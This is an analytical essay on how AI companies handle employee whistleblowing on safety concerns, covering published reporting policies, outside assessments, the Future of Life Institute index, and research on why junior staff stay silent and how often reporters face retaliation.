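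The cost formula shows how much this exception could matter. In the earlier example, the employee faced a 30% chance of retaliation and an expected cost of $36,000. Suppose half of that 30% comes from open retaliation, such as dismissal, and half from poor reviews and missed promotions, with equal losses in both cases. If the ban prevents two-thirds of open retaliation but no poor reviews or missed promotions, the chance of retaliation falls to 20% and the expected cost to $24,000. If it prevented two-thirds of both, the expected cost would be $12,000.

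OpenAI says it may contact people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. This check applies only to certain complaints, such as harassment, discrimination and retaliation, and is not part of the process for safety concerns. Even where it applies, it would come too early to detect retaliation through a bad annual review.

The policy does little about the other two factors, the size of the loss and the share of it that no remedy can restore. It does not promise to restore a job, protect unvested shares, pay legal fees or help with a visa. The India appendix makes a small exception by letting staff there ask for a different reporting line, a different work location or leave during a sexual harassment inquiry. A similar right for anyone who reports a safety concern would let a junior employee get away from a hostile manager before the damage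 was done.

Employees also may not be able to enforce the ban on retaliation in court. AIWI notes that the policy contains no language making the ban legally binding, and that the at-will terms in American technology contracts usually preserve the company's full discretion. Where no statute applies, an employee may have no legal claim if the company breaks its promise.

Confidentiality rules limit what the employee can do with the evidence. OpenAI still prohibits current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy treats leaking to the media as misconduct, along with taking company documents outside its IT systems "unless protected by law". An employee who expects to be dismissed will want copies of the emails that prove their case, but may need a lawyer to work out whether that exception applies.

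### How the other companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the broadest comparison. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Most of the criteria come from international standards for whistleblowing systems, and some are specific to AI. The institute used public documents and companies' survey answers available up to 3 June 2026, and gave a 0 where it had no information. Microsoft was not scored, though the institute names it among large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

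| Company | What outsiders can read | Who receives AI safety reports | Changes in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework; its general whistleblowing policy is internal | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer (December 2025 version) | More channels; staff can make informal inquiries | 5.7 |
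| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Channels listed in the code | No new public policy | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | The full policy | Compliance | Revised and expanded in January | 5.4 |
| Meta | Its code of conduct and harassment policy | Planned: an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Drafting a procedure for AI risks | 4.7 |
| xAI | A statement that staff can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | Not public | No new public policy | 1.0 |
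| Microsoft | Annual whistleblowing statistics | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not scored |

The top three scores are too close to rank the companies. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, although the policy promises it. It gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, although that channel is hard to find in the text. Changing the first score to 10 would raise OpenAI's total to about 5.6, and changing the second to 0 would bring it back to 5.4. OpenAI also got full marks for its deadlines, which apply to misconduct and not to safety concerns.

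Google's score depends heavily on the company's answers to the institute, which outsiders can't check against a published policy. AIWI's campaign page on whistleblowing policies, *AI Companies*, cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google in the bottom three. The two assessments used different evidence and may not have examined the same rules, so neither settles how well Google DeepMind protects a junior researcher in London or California.

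Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Anthropic lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the framework. An employee with a concern outside the framework can use the forum, but would have to check internal documents to see what protection applies.

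AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports at Anthropic go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), says that this officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release models. Someone who thought a release had breached the safety framework would therefore report it to a person who might have approved it. Complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to the president, but the president is also an executive. Anthropic has since added channels, but the Future of Life Institute still scored it 0 on having a separate route for complaints about executives.

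Meta's planned procedure has a similar weakness. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but all reports will reach the Chief AI Officer, among others. A junior employee might reasonably expect that person to have a stake in the models the report is about.

### Recipients outside management

Companies could give staff a contact outside the chain of command for complaints about leaders. The ethics board that Schuett and colleagues proposed could be that contact if its members did not depend on the chief executive for their positions. Another option is an internal audit team, which in many large companies reports to a board committee. Few AI companies seem ready to use one. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of 12 companies' safety frameworks gave internal audit no role, and Microsoft's scored highest on this point, at 50%.

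OpenAI and Anthropic already have bodies that could take reports of safety concerns. OpenAI's board committee can review safety decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors. Giving every intern the address of one of these bodies would take little effort. The recipients would still need technical help, and a way to get it without revealing the reporter's name to the team under investigation.

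Independent recipients can help protect a reporter's identity by keeping the report away from the people it criticises. They can also reduce the risk of retaliation, provided someone stays responsible for the reporter afterwards. None of the nine companies in the index scored any points for monitoring retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation.

### What the safety frameworks leave out

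A company could also put its promises to staff in its frontier safety framework. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). A score of 25% meant the company had partly addressed the point with few details. They gave wording such as "may consider" a lower score than a firm promise.

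The freedom to speak up falls under risk culture, along with the tone set by leaders and staff awareness of risk. Risk culture is one of six parts of risk governance. On risk governance overall, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The other six companies ranged from 38% for G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, to 7% for Cohere. On risk culture, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

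These figures cover only the frameworks, so OpenAI's ban on retaliation, which was in a separate policy, could not raise its score. xAI scored 50% on risk culture, partly for stating its commitment to safety, even though it has published no policy that a worried employee could consult. The assessment predates Anthropic's February 2026 framework.

It still matters which document contains the promise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the framework bans retaliation, the state might therefore have a reason to enforce the ban, and the employee would not have to do so alone.

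Frameworks can also help with anonymity in a way that the raising-concerns policies do not. Anthropic's framework included a commitment to share summaries of its model evaluations with staff, and OpenAI's lets employees request summaries of test results. If 500 people have read about a worrying result, a manager can't narrow the source of a complaint down to the five who ran the test, but this works only if the summary includes that result.

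### The campaign for published policies and figures

In July 2025, AIWI began asking companies to publish their policies, with the support of more than 35 organisations and individuals. Of the six companies it tracked, only OpenAI had already done so. *Call on AI Companies* argues that publication would let employees compare protections before they take a job and let outsiders point out gaps. It also argues that these policies contain no trade secrets. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both signed the appeal, so the main outside assessments of these policies and frameworks come from groups that had already taken a position on publication.

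The companies reacted differently. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025. OpenAI discussed AIWI's criticisms of its old policy with AIWI. Its new policy at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, although OpenAI says it had begun the revision before receiving them. One company, which The Information does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblower policy is available to all its staff and summarised in its public code of conduct.

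AIWI's second request is that companies publish how many reports they received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation, what share of the people who reported concerns later left, and how satisfied they were with the process. No AI company in its campaign has done this. Anthropic has come closest, by promising to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews. By comparison, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

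Nobody can work out these figures from a policy's text. Two companies could adopt OpenAI's exact policy, yet one might investigate every report and the other none. The text doesn't settle individual disputes either. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, its policy banned retaliation and listed mishandling restricted data as misconduct, so the policy is consistent with both the researchers' account and the company's.

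The number of reports means little by itself, because a company that received none may have had no problems or may have had staff who didn't trust the hotline. Comparing what happens to people who report concerns with what happens to their colleagues is more informative. Suppose 50 people at a company raised concerns under their own names and 12 of them left within a year, while 12% of all staff left. At that rate, about six of the 50 would have left, and chance alone would produce 12 or more departures only about 1% of the time. That wouldn't prove retaliation, since unhappy employees may be more likely both to report and to leave, but it would give the board a good reason to find out why the 12 left.

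The company could not include anonymous reporters in this comparison because it wouldn't know who they were, and they may be the people who most feared retaliation. To learn what happened to them, the company would have to survey all staff, who would have to trust that the survey was anonymous too.

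## Why junior staff stay silent even when a channel exists

Figures on people who reported a concern leave out those who had one but stayed silent. People stay silent partly because they expect reporting to harm them, but they also consider whether a report would change anything.

Suppose the employee in the earlier example, who faces an expected cost of $36,000, would give up $100,000 to see the problem fixed. If they think a report has a 50% chance of getting it fixed, reporting is worth $50,000 to them, and they report the problem. If they think the chance is 25%, reporting is worth only $25,000, and they stay silent even though the risk of retaliation is the same. A better ban on retaliation would change their mind only if it brought the expected cost below $25,000. An employee who is sure that nobody will listen stays silent if reporting has any expected cost.

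Most people decide whether to raise a concern based on a rough sense of how risky it is for them and how likely they are to be heard. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, lists the perceived safety and efficacy of speaking up among the main influences on whether hospital staff do it.

### What people are afraid of

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about times when they had kept a concern to themselves. They worked in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries, and all were taking part-time management classes at one university. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

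The employees' most common fear, mentioned by 30%, was being labeled a "troublemaker" or "complainer". Another 27.5% worried about damaging relationships they relied on for information or help, 25% thought speaking up would be futile, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. Some people gave several reasons, so these groups overlap. A company that bans retaliation is mainly addressing the fear of punishment, and many of these employees had other reasons to keep quiet.

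Being labelled a troublemaker can also lead to the same losses as punishment. Milliken and colleagues suggest how, in a part of their paper that they call speculative. Once the label sticks, coworkers hear the person's ordinary questions in meetings as attempts to cause trouble. They begin to leave the person out of discussions and are slower to help. The person's work then suffers, and so do their chances of promotion. A manager can then write a poor review that is accurate, and OpenAI's exception for honest feedback would cover it, even though the decline began when the person raised a concern.

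Junior staff have more reason to worry that speaking up will be dangerous and futile. About a third of the interviewees gave their lack of experience, tenure or rank as a reason for staying silent. One explained, "I was young and had an entry level position." Milliken and colleagues reason that people in low positions expect worse consequences because they have little power, and doubt that anyone will take them seriously.

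The study is small, and it relies on what people remembered and chose to tell. It did not compare junior staff with senior staff. But ambitious people in consulting and finance, who depend on colleagues' goodwill to get their work done, have a lot in common with employees at an AI company, probably more than nurses or pilots do.

### Learning the rules by watching others

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said colleagues also knew about the problem and were uncomfortable raising it. Several had learned from other people's experience what was safe. One woman at a financial services firm knew somebody had already taken the matter to the boss, who had replied that they "got what you deserved". She decided that speaking up would achieve nothing and would only damage her standing.

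In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken explain how a whole workforce can come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The article summarises a theory they published in 2000, which they based on earlier research rather than a test of their own. The process starts with managers who dislike criticism, especially from below, and who assume that staff are self-interested and that management knows best. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, rarely ask for opinions and react badly to the ones they get. Their staff discuss these experiences with each other, and the belief becomes shared. Morrison and Milliken call the result organisational silence.

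Staff can also overestimate the danger of speaking up. Morrison and Milliken give the example of an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude that the dissent was the reason, and the story spreads. It may be wrong, but the company can do little to correct it without discussing the employee's performance.

Confidentiality makes the problem worse by hiding a reporting channel's successes. If an engineer reports a flaw through a hotline and Compliance gets it fixed without revealing who reported it, colleagues don't see that the channel worked, but they do notice if the engineer is dismissed. Staff who judge the channel by what they see will therefore tend to underrate it, which is a practical reason to publish summaries of how reports ended.

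The theory also predicts extra pressure on people who differ from the majority. Morrison and Milliken expect managers to be more suspicious of bad news from someone unlike themselves. This prediction is plausible, but Olson and colleagues' survey of software practitioners found that women and Black respondents were more likely to feel that their opinions counted.

People may stay silent even if they have never seen speaking up go badly at their own company. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied beliefs that people take for granted and seldom examine about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, such as the belief that one should never correct the boss in front of others. In their interviews at a large corporation, such beliefs lay behind employees' reluctance to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then surveyed people elsewhere to check whether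 they held the same beliefs, and in two further studies developed questionnaires to measure five of them. The answers helped predict who stayed silent, even after accounting for other known causes.

These beliefs can undermine a raising-concerns policy. The policy may invite an intern to contact Compliance about a vice-president's decision, but an intern who has always believed that going over the boss's head is disloyal may never seriously consider it. Colleagues can reinforce the belief. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, a study of 696 employees at 67 organisations, found that members of a team tend to hold similar views on when speaking up is unwise.

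### Different teams under the same rules

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) found that teams in the same company differed in how safe their members felt, which suggests that written rules don't decide whether people feel safe. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief among a team's members that they can take risks with each other, such as admitting an error, without embarrassment, rejection or punishment. She surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, asking, for example, how far they agreed that "It is safe to take a risk on this team."

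The answers varied widely between teams. Psychological safety was higher in teams whose leaders coached and supported them, with a correlation of 0.63 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was also higher in teams with better access to resources and information. Members of psychologically safer teams reported asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing mistakes more often (a correlation of 0.80).

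Part of that relationship could come from people in a good mood giving favourable answers to every question. Edmondson therefore asked managers outside each team to rate how well it sought feedback and learned, and their ratings still correlated with the team's psychological safety (0.60). The study can't show that good leaders cause psychological safety, since a confident team may make its leader better. It also measured everyday openness rather than willingness to report a manager to Compliance.

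Her earlier research in hospitals found similar contrasts between teams of nurses. A nurse on one team said the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake. A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" An outsider could not have learned of this difference from the hospital's rules. Similarly, a graduate comparing AI companies' published policies can't tell which manager they will get.

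New staff may lose their initial confidence after they join. Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson studied more than 10,000 employees of one large organisation (quoted in Roberto, 2024). On average, newcomers arrived with higher psychological safety than longer-serving staff, lost it quickly and took years to regain it. According to CIPD, a professional body for human resources, the participants were American healthcare workers, whom the researchers followed between 2017 and 2021.

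These averages don't show why confidence fell, but one likely reason is that employees learn from their colleagues' experience. If the same happens at AI companies, a talk about the hotline in an employee's first week comes when they are least worried about using it, and six months later they may remember the talk but no longer believe it.

### When the boss's manner changes and the rules do not

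*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) tested the effect of a superior's behaviour more directly, in a trial with 55 medical students. Researchers trained the students on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The researchers randomly assigned students to hear either encouraging remarks from the surgeon, such as "Your opinion is important", or discouraging ones, such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Everything else in the operation was the same.

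The surgeon then made a deliberate mistake by telling the student to cut without burning first. The researchers counted students as speaking up if they questioned the instruction and did not cut.

| Surgeon's manner | Students | Spoke up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Discouraging | 27 | 8 | 30% |

The difference is 52 percentage points. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be between about 30 and 75 points, but even 30 would be a large effect from a few sentences. The two groups did not differ significantly in personality, sex or level of training, so the trial gives little support to the idea that speaking up depends mainly on character.

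The students had just learned the correct procedure, so they had good reason to think the surgeon was wrong. A junior researcher with a worrying test result usually has more room for doubt, which makes it easier to give in to a confident superior. The students also had no job or visa to lose. On the other hand, the researcher has days to think and can ask a friend for advice, while the students had seconds. The exact percentages won't carry over to an AI company, but there is no obvious reason junior staff there would pay less attention to how a superior reacts.

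The trial shows that a superior's manner can make a large difference when the rules stay the same. It did not test a written policy, so it leaves open how much a good one would have helped the students with the discouraging surgeon.

Surveys of trainees suggest that clear rules are not enough to make them speak up. In *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital*, students read about a colleague who failed to disinfect their hands, which breaks one of the best-known rules in medicine. On average, they rated the risk to the patient 4.9, their discomfort about speaking up 6.0, and their likelihood of speaking up only 2.3. Students who thought the hospital had a better climate for speaking up rated themselves more likely to do so.

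Whether trainees speak up also depends on whom they would have to challenge. Murphy's *To err is human. To speak up?* reports on a survey of interns and residents, the most junior doctors in American hospitals. They were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior doctor than by a nurse or another trainee. The survey went to 1,800 people at six academic medical centres, and 47% replied.

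### Teaching junior people to challenge

Companies can try to train junior staff to speak up in spite of their superiors, and aviation has done this the longest. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. Investigators concluded that the captain had not responded properly to his crew's remarks about fuel. They also thought the other two crew members had either not grasped how serious the situation was or failed to convey their concern.

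Airlines later developed crew resource management, which teaches crews to work as a team. Junior members practise stating a concern firmly, and captains practise asking for information and listening to it. Under one version of the "two-challenge rule", a pilot who challenges the other twice and gets no response takes over the controls, because the other pilot may be incapacitated.

In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training. Crews generally liked the training and learned from it, and their behaviour tended to change as intended. The reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer, because accidents are too rare to show the effect of one kind of training and aviation was changing in other ways, including through confidential incident reporting.

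Hospitals adapted these methods, but junior doctors can't take over the controls. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a training exercise for anaesthesia residents, describes the steps they learn instead. The resident first states the concern, the problem and a solution, firmly and respectfully. If the senior doctor ignores this, the resident repeats it and makes sure the senior doctor acknowledges hearing it. If that fails, the resident uses stronger phrases, such as "This is a safety issue", or goes to a supervisor.

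Training staff to speak up has had mixed results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) examined 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in health care. In one, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anaesthesiologists ways of speaking up, and they then spoke up more in simulations. The improvement was smaller than the team had expected, given that it had told participants they would have opportunities to practise.

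*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, a randomised trial of similar training, found no significant effect. In the trial, 35 experienced anaesthesiologists took a 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation and 36 took it afterwards. The simulation gave them reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist, and the two groups did not differ significantly in speaking up to any of the three. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthesiologist. The obstacles participants mentioned most often included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and expected repercussions. A workshop can teach people what to say, but it does little to remove these obstacles.

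Those participants were established doctors, so the trial doesn't settle what training can do for beginners. At an Irish teaching hospital, 110 interns attended a course modelled on crew resource management, which included films of senior doctors describing situations that had tested their ability to speak up as interns. The interns knew more afterwards, and there was some sign that they had become more willing in principle to challenge seniors, but their behaviour did not change. The 2014 hospital review found two studies in which interns and residents did speak up more after training, so training can help beginners but doesn't reliably do so.

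Some of the better results came from programmes in which senior people made clear that they supported speaking up. Sayre and colleagues showed nurses videos of senior staff saying they expected nurses to speak up and would back them. The nurses then discussed what stood in their way and made plans. Their scores for speaking up rose, while a comparison group's did not. But the scores came from questionnaires and lists of the nurses' own behaviour, so the nurses may partly have reported what they knew the hospital wanted.

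*Maybe I'm not that approachable* criticises this field of research for focusing on making subordinates braver, often with serious harm to their relationships, and paying too little attention to what leaders do. The researchers ran a simulation 13 times with 39 obstetricians, midwives, nurses and other staff. The senior obstetrician secretly followed a script that included five errors of judgement or lapses in professional behaviour.

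*The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, based on the same kind of simulation, reports that less powerful team members did try to protect the patient, but mostly indirectly. Hinting or asking a question is safer because everyone can pretend afterwards that it was not a challenge.

Junior staff at an AI company may hint at a concern instead of stating it directly. A researcher who asks in a meeting, "Did we run that test on the final version?" may feel that they have raised a concern. The manager may hear a routine question, answer it and forget it. Nobody records a report, so no deadline starts and nobody watches for retaliation. If the researcher's next review is poor, they have little evidence that they objected. Training managers to notice hints and ask what lies behind them might achieve more than telling interns to be direct.

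### What AI company staff know about their channels

Little is known about how staff at AI companies see their employers' policies, and most of the evidence comes from campaigners. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier companies and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap that could make their working lives harder. One person who felt poorly informed said of the company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

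According to one former insider, managers were automatically notified when someone took training on how to report concerns internally. If so, an employee could attract suspicion just by learning how the hotline works. A company can avoid this by requiring everyone to take the training, so that taking it doesn't single anyone out. Publishing the policy also helps, because staff can read it at home without leaving a record on the company's systems.

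*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a June 2025 report by the Center for AI Policy and three other organisations, quotes answers from an anonymous survey of AI employees. One employee expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A ban on retaliation is least likely to stop consequences of this kind. Another knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would have broken a confidentiality agreement. A third thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. A company whose staff don't trust its hotline may therefore first learn of a problem from the press.

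Most of this evidence comes from one group, AIWI, which was called OAISIS when it ran the survey. AIWI's campaign quotes the same answer about subtle consequences, and the campaign gives the group an interest in showing that the present systems fail. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how large a "large share" is. People who talk to such a group are also more likely than their colleagues to have had a bad experience.

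AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* does mention that conversations with insiders left an "okay" impression of the system at one unnamed company. All this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI has since expanded its policy and Anthropic has published part of its own, so staff at those companies may now know more about the channels, but publication alone doesn't show whether they trust them more.

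Companies could find out whether and why junior staff stay silent with a short anonymous survey. It would ask all staff whether they know where to take a concern, what they think would happen if they did, and whether they have ever kept one to themselves. The results for first-year employees and contractors would matter most, because a good company average could hide a bad result for them. Companies would have to report separate results only for groups large enough to keep individual answers anonymous.

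### The staff who criticised their employers openly

In September 2026, some employees of leading AI companies seemed unafraid to speak up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes several of their posts on X. Mikita Balesni, who identified himself as an OpenAI employee, put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang, also at OpenAI, warned of the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself.

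Several OpenAI researchers criticised the whole company in public under their own names, which is evidence that not everyone at these companies is too frightened to talk. By contrast, many of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed could discuss their own tasks at work but not wider problems with the organisation.

The revolt is weaker evidence about junior staff. The posts came from researchers, and Curi's reporting earlier in the year had described elite researchers as leading it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning about the leading laboratories, was only 27, but he had previously worked at OpenAI, and someone hired by two leading companies can expect to find another job. He also spoke as he was leaving, when Anthropic could no longer dismiss him. An intern hoping for a first permanent job is in a very different position, as is an engineer who, after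 losing a job, would have 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country.

Whether employees speak up also depends on the subject. An employee could feel free to post about extinction risk and still be afraid to report that a particular manager skipped a test before a launch. Many people in the industry were discussing extinction risk that September, so one more employee who joined in did not stand out much. A report about the skipped test accuses someone, and only a few people could have written it. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, the subject that people most often felt unable to raise was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss.

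Openness can spread in the same way as silence. A junior employee who sees a colleague criticise the company and keep their job learns that speaking up can be safe, which no written policy could have taught them. But junior staff will also have noticed that OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang a few weeks later, for reasons that remain in dispute.

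## What happens to people after they report

Junior staff usually judge the risk of reporting from the few cases they hear about. Researchers have collected much broader evidence, though almost none of it comes from AI companies. It bears on how common retaliation is, whether formal procedures make it rarer, and whether a person's rank changes the risk. These are separate questions, but people often quote a figure for one as if it answered another.

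### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what a government office for AI whistleblowers could learn from other industries. They randomly selected 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work.

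Of these 30 whistleblowers, 17 (57%) clearly suffered retaliation. The sources were unclear about another three, so the total could be as high as 20 (67%). Thirteen (43%) clearly suffered harm to their careers, and another four may have, which would bring that total to 17 (57%).

The most common forms of retaliation were harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%). At least four people received death threats. But speaking up helped the careers of 17–30% and made little or no difference to 23–40%.

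Like AIWI's collection, these 30 cases don't show how likely a junior employee is to suffer retaliation, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a case more newsworthy. If only 20% of all people who report suffered retaliation, but they were eight times as likely as the others to become well known, two-thirds of well-known whistleblowers would have suffered retaliation. That is the top of Beri and Baker's range.

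Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. The sample also contains few junior people. The average age was 45, and although at least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. That leaves five or six insiders who were more junior or whose rank was unclear, too few to give a meaningful rate.

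Half of the 30 people first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. These figures probably understate how well internal channels work, because people rarely become famous for raising a concern that their company quietly fixes.

### What the large surveys count

Surveys of ordinary employees avoid the bias towards famous cases. One of the longest-running is the Global Business Ethics Survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American professional association. Employees say whether they have seen misconduct at work, whether they reported it and whether they then experienced retaliation.

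The share of American employees who say they faced retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from 12% in 2007 to 22% in 2011, according to IR Magazine's *Retaliation against employees who report corporate misconduct on the rise* (2012). Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) puts it at 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. The newest American figure is 49% for 2023, from Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025).

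The real risk of retaliation is unlikely to have nearly doubled in three years and then fallen by more than a third. In 2017, people could answer only yes or no. In 2020, they could say that retaliation had followed every report, some reports or none, and ECI counted either of the first two answers as a yes. The pandemic was also disrupting workplaces that year. Some of the answers also look odd. For example, 19% of the Americans said that someone had stolen personal or work items from them in retaliation, although 57% of those surveyed had started working remotely at least some of the time.

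The two ECI publications also give different reporting rates for 2020. The 2021 report says that 86% of Americans who saw misconduct that year reported it, while the 2025 announcement gives 71%. It is therefore safer to treat the 49% as a rough figure for 2023 than as proof of a fall. The 49% is also based on only about 800 people, because 46% of the roughly 2,800 Americans surveyed had seen misconduct and 64% of those had reported it.

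The survey measures perceived retaliation, and people can be wrong about whether they were retaliated against. The count includes what IR Magazine calls an "errant perception", such as when someone blames their report for missing a promotion they would not have got anyway. The survey can also miss real retaliation, since an intern may never learn that a manager crossed their name off the list for permanent jobs. A survey of people in work also misses anyone who lost a job over a report and hasn't found another.

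The 49% is the chance of any retaliation. The survey doesn't give the chance of losing a career, which is a very different number. Many people in these surveys suffered something much smaller, such as colleagues who began to ignore them. It would therefore be a mistake to put the 49% straight into the cost formula from the earlier example, which assumed a loss of $200,000 each time. Doing so would raise the employee's expected cost from $36,000 to $58,800.

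### Why senior staff say they suffer more

In the 2020 survey, among people who had reported misconduct, 92% of top managers said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 45% of non-managers. In the *Global Integrity Report* by the accounting and consulting firm EY, four in ten board members said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting, compared with 16% of employees.

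These results contradict the idea that retaliation falls mainly on the most junior people, but they do not show what people of different ranks would face for the same report. In the 2020 survey, top managers were more likely to report what they saw (95%, against 64% of non-managers), and someone who reports more problems has more chances to suffer retaliation. Managers also saw different problems. For example, 38% of top managers knew of conflicts of interest, against 9% of non-managers, and a report about a fellow director's business interests may threaten powerful people.

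The gap was much smaller in 2013, when ECI's figures imply that about 30% of top managers and 21% of non-managers suffered retaliation. Part of the later difference could come from the change in the survey's answer choices.

Junior staff who expected retaliation may have kept quiet, which would make reporting look safer than it is. Of every 100 non-managers who saw misconduct in 2020, 64 reported it, and about 29 of those 64 suffered retaliation. If the other 36 had also reported it and had faced an 80% chance of retaliation, about 29 more would have suffered it, and the retaliation rate would have been 58% instead of 45%. The 80% is hypothetical, but people who stay silent out of fear sometimes have good reason to.

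The surveys do not show whether junior staff are more likely than senior staff to face retaliation, but retaliation can still harm them more because they have smaller savings and less of a reputation to fall back on.

### Complaint procedures for harassment

To learn whether a procedure helps, researchers have to compare workplaces with and without it, or the same workplace before and after adopting it, because retaliation rates alone are not enough. Some of the best evidence from such comparisons concerns sexual harassment complaints. A person who complains of harassment, like an employee who reports that a vice-president skipped a safety test, often accuses someone more powerful and relies on the employer to investigate and prevent retaliation. However, the person complaining of harassment is usually the victim rather than a witness, as a safety reporter usually is.

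Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, studied 805 private American employers between 1971 and 2002. They couldn't observe harassment or retaliation directly, so they looked at the share of managers who were women. Harassment often drives women to leave their jobs, so a procedure that works should raise that share over time, and one that backfires should lower it. They compared each employer's share before and after it introduced a procedure, controlling for its other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

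On average, the procedures had no statistically clear effect on the share of white, Black or Hispanic women in management, but the share of Asian-American women fell. *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020) reports that in the quarter of workplaces with the fewest women managers (at most 6.7%), the share fell over several years by 14% for Black women and by 10% each for Hispanic and Asian-American women. These percentages are relative, so if Black women held 1% of the management jobs at a company, a 14% fall would take them to 0.86%.

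The harm was smaller where more managers were women. In the quarter of workplaces with the highest share of women managers, the negative effect on Black and Asian-American women disappeared, and the share of Hispanic women rose. Only white women did slightly worse there, and that result was barely significant. Dobbin and Kalev attribute the improvement for minority women to who receives the complaint, because earlier research found that women are more likely than men to believe reports of harassment. If they are right, the same written procedure can protect people or drive them out, depending on who receives their complaints.

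Dobbin and Kalev blame retaliation for the losses. They cite a survey of federal workers in which two-thirds of the women who had complained suffered it. But their own study did not measure retaliation, and some women may have left because the investigation went nowhere. In their 2020 article for managers, they also claim more than the evidence supports. They write that the total number of women in management declined after companies introduced procedures, but most of the average effects in the 2019 study were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

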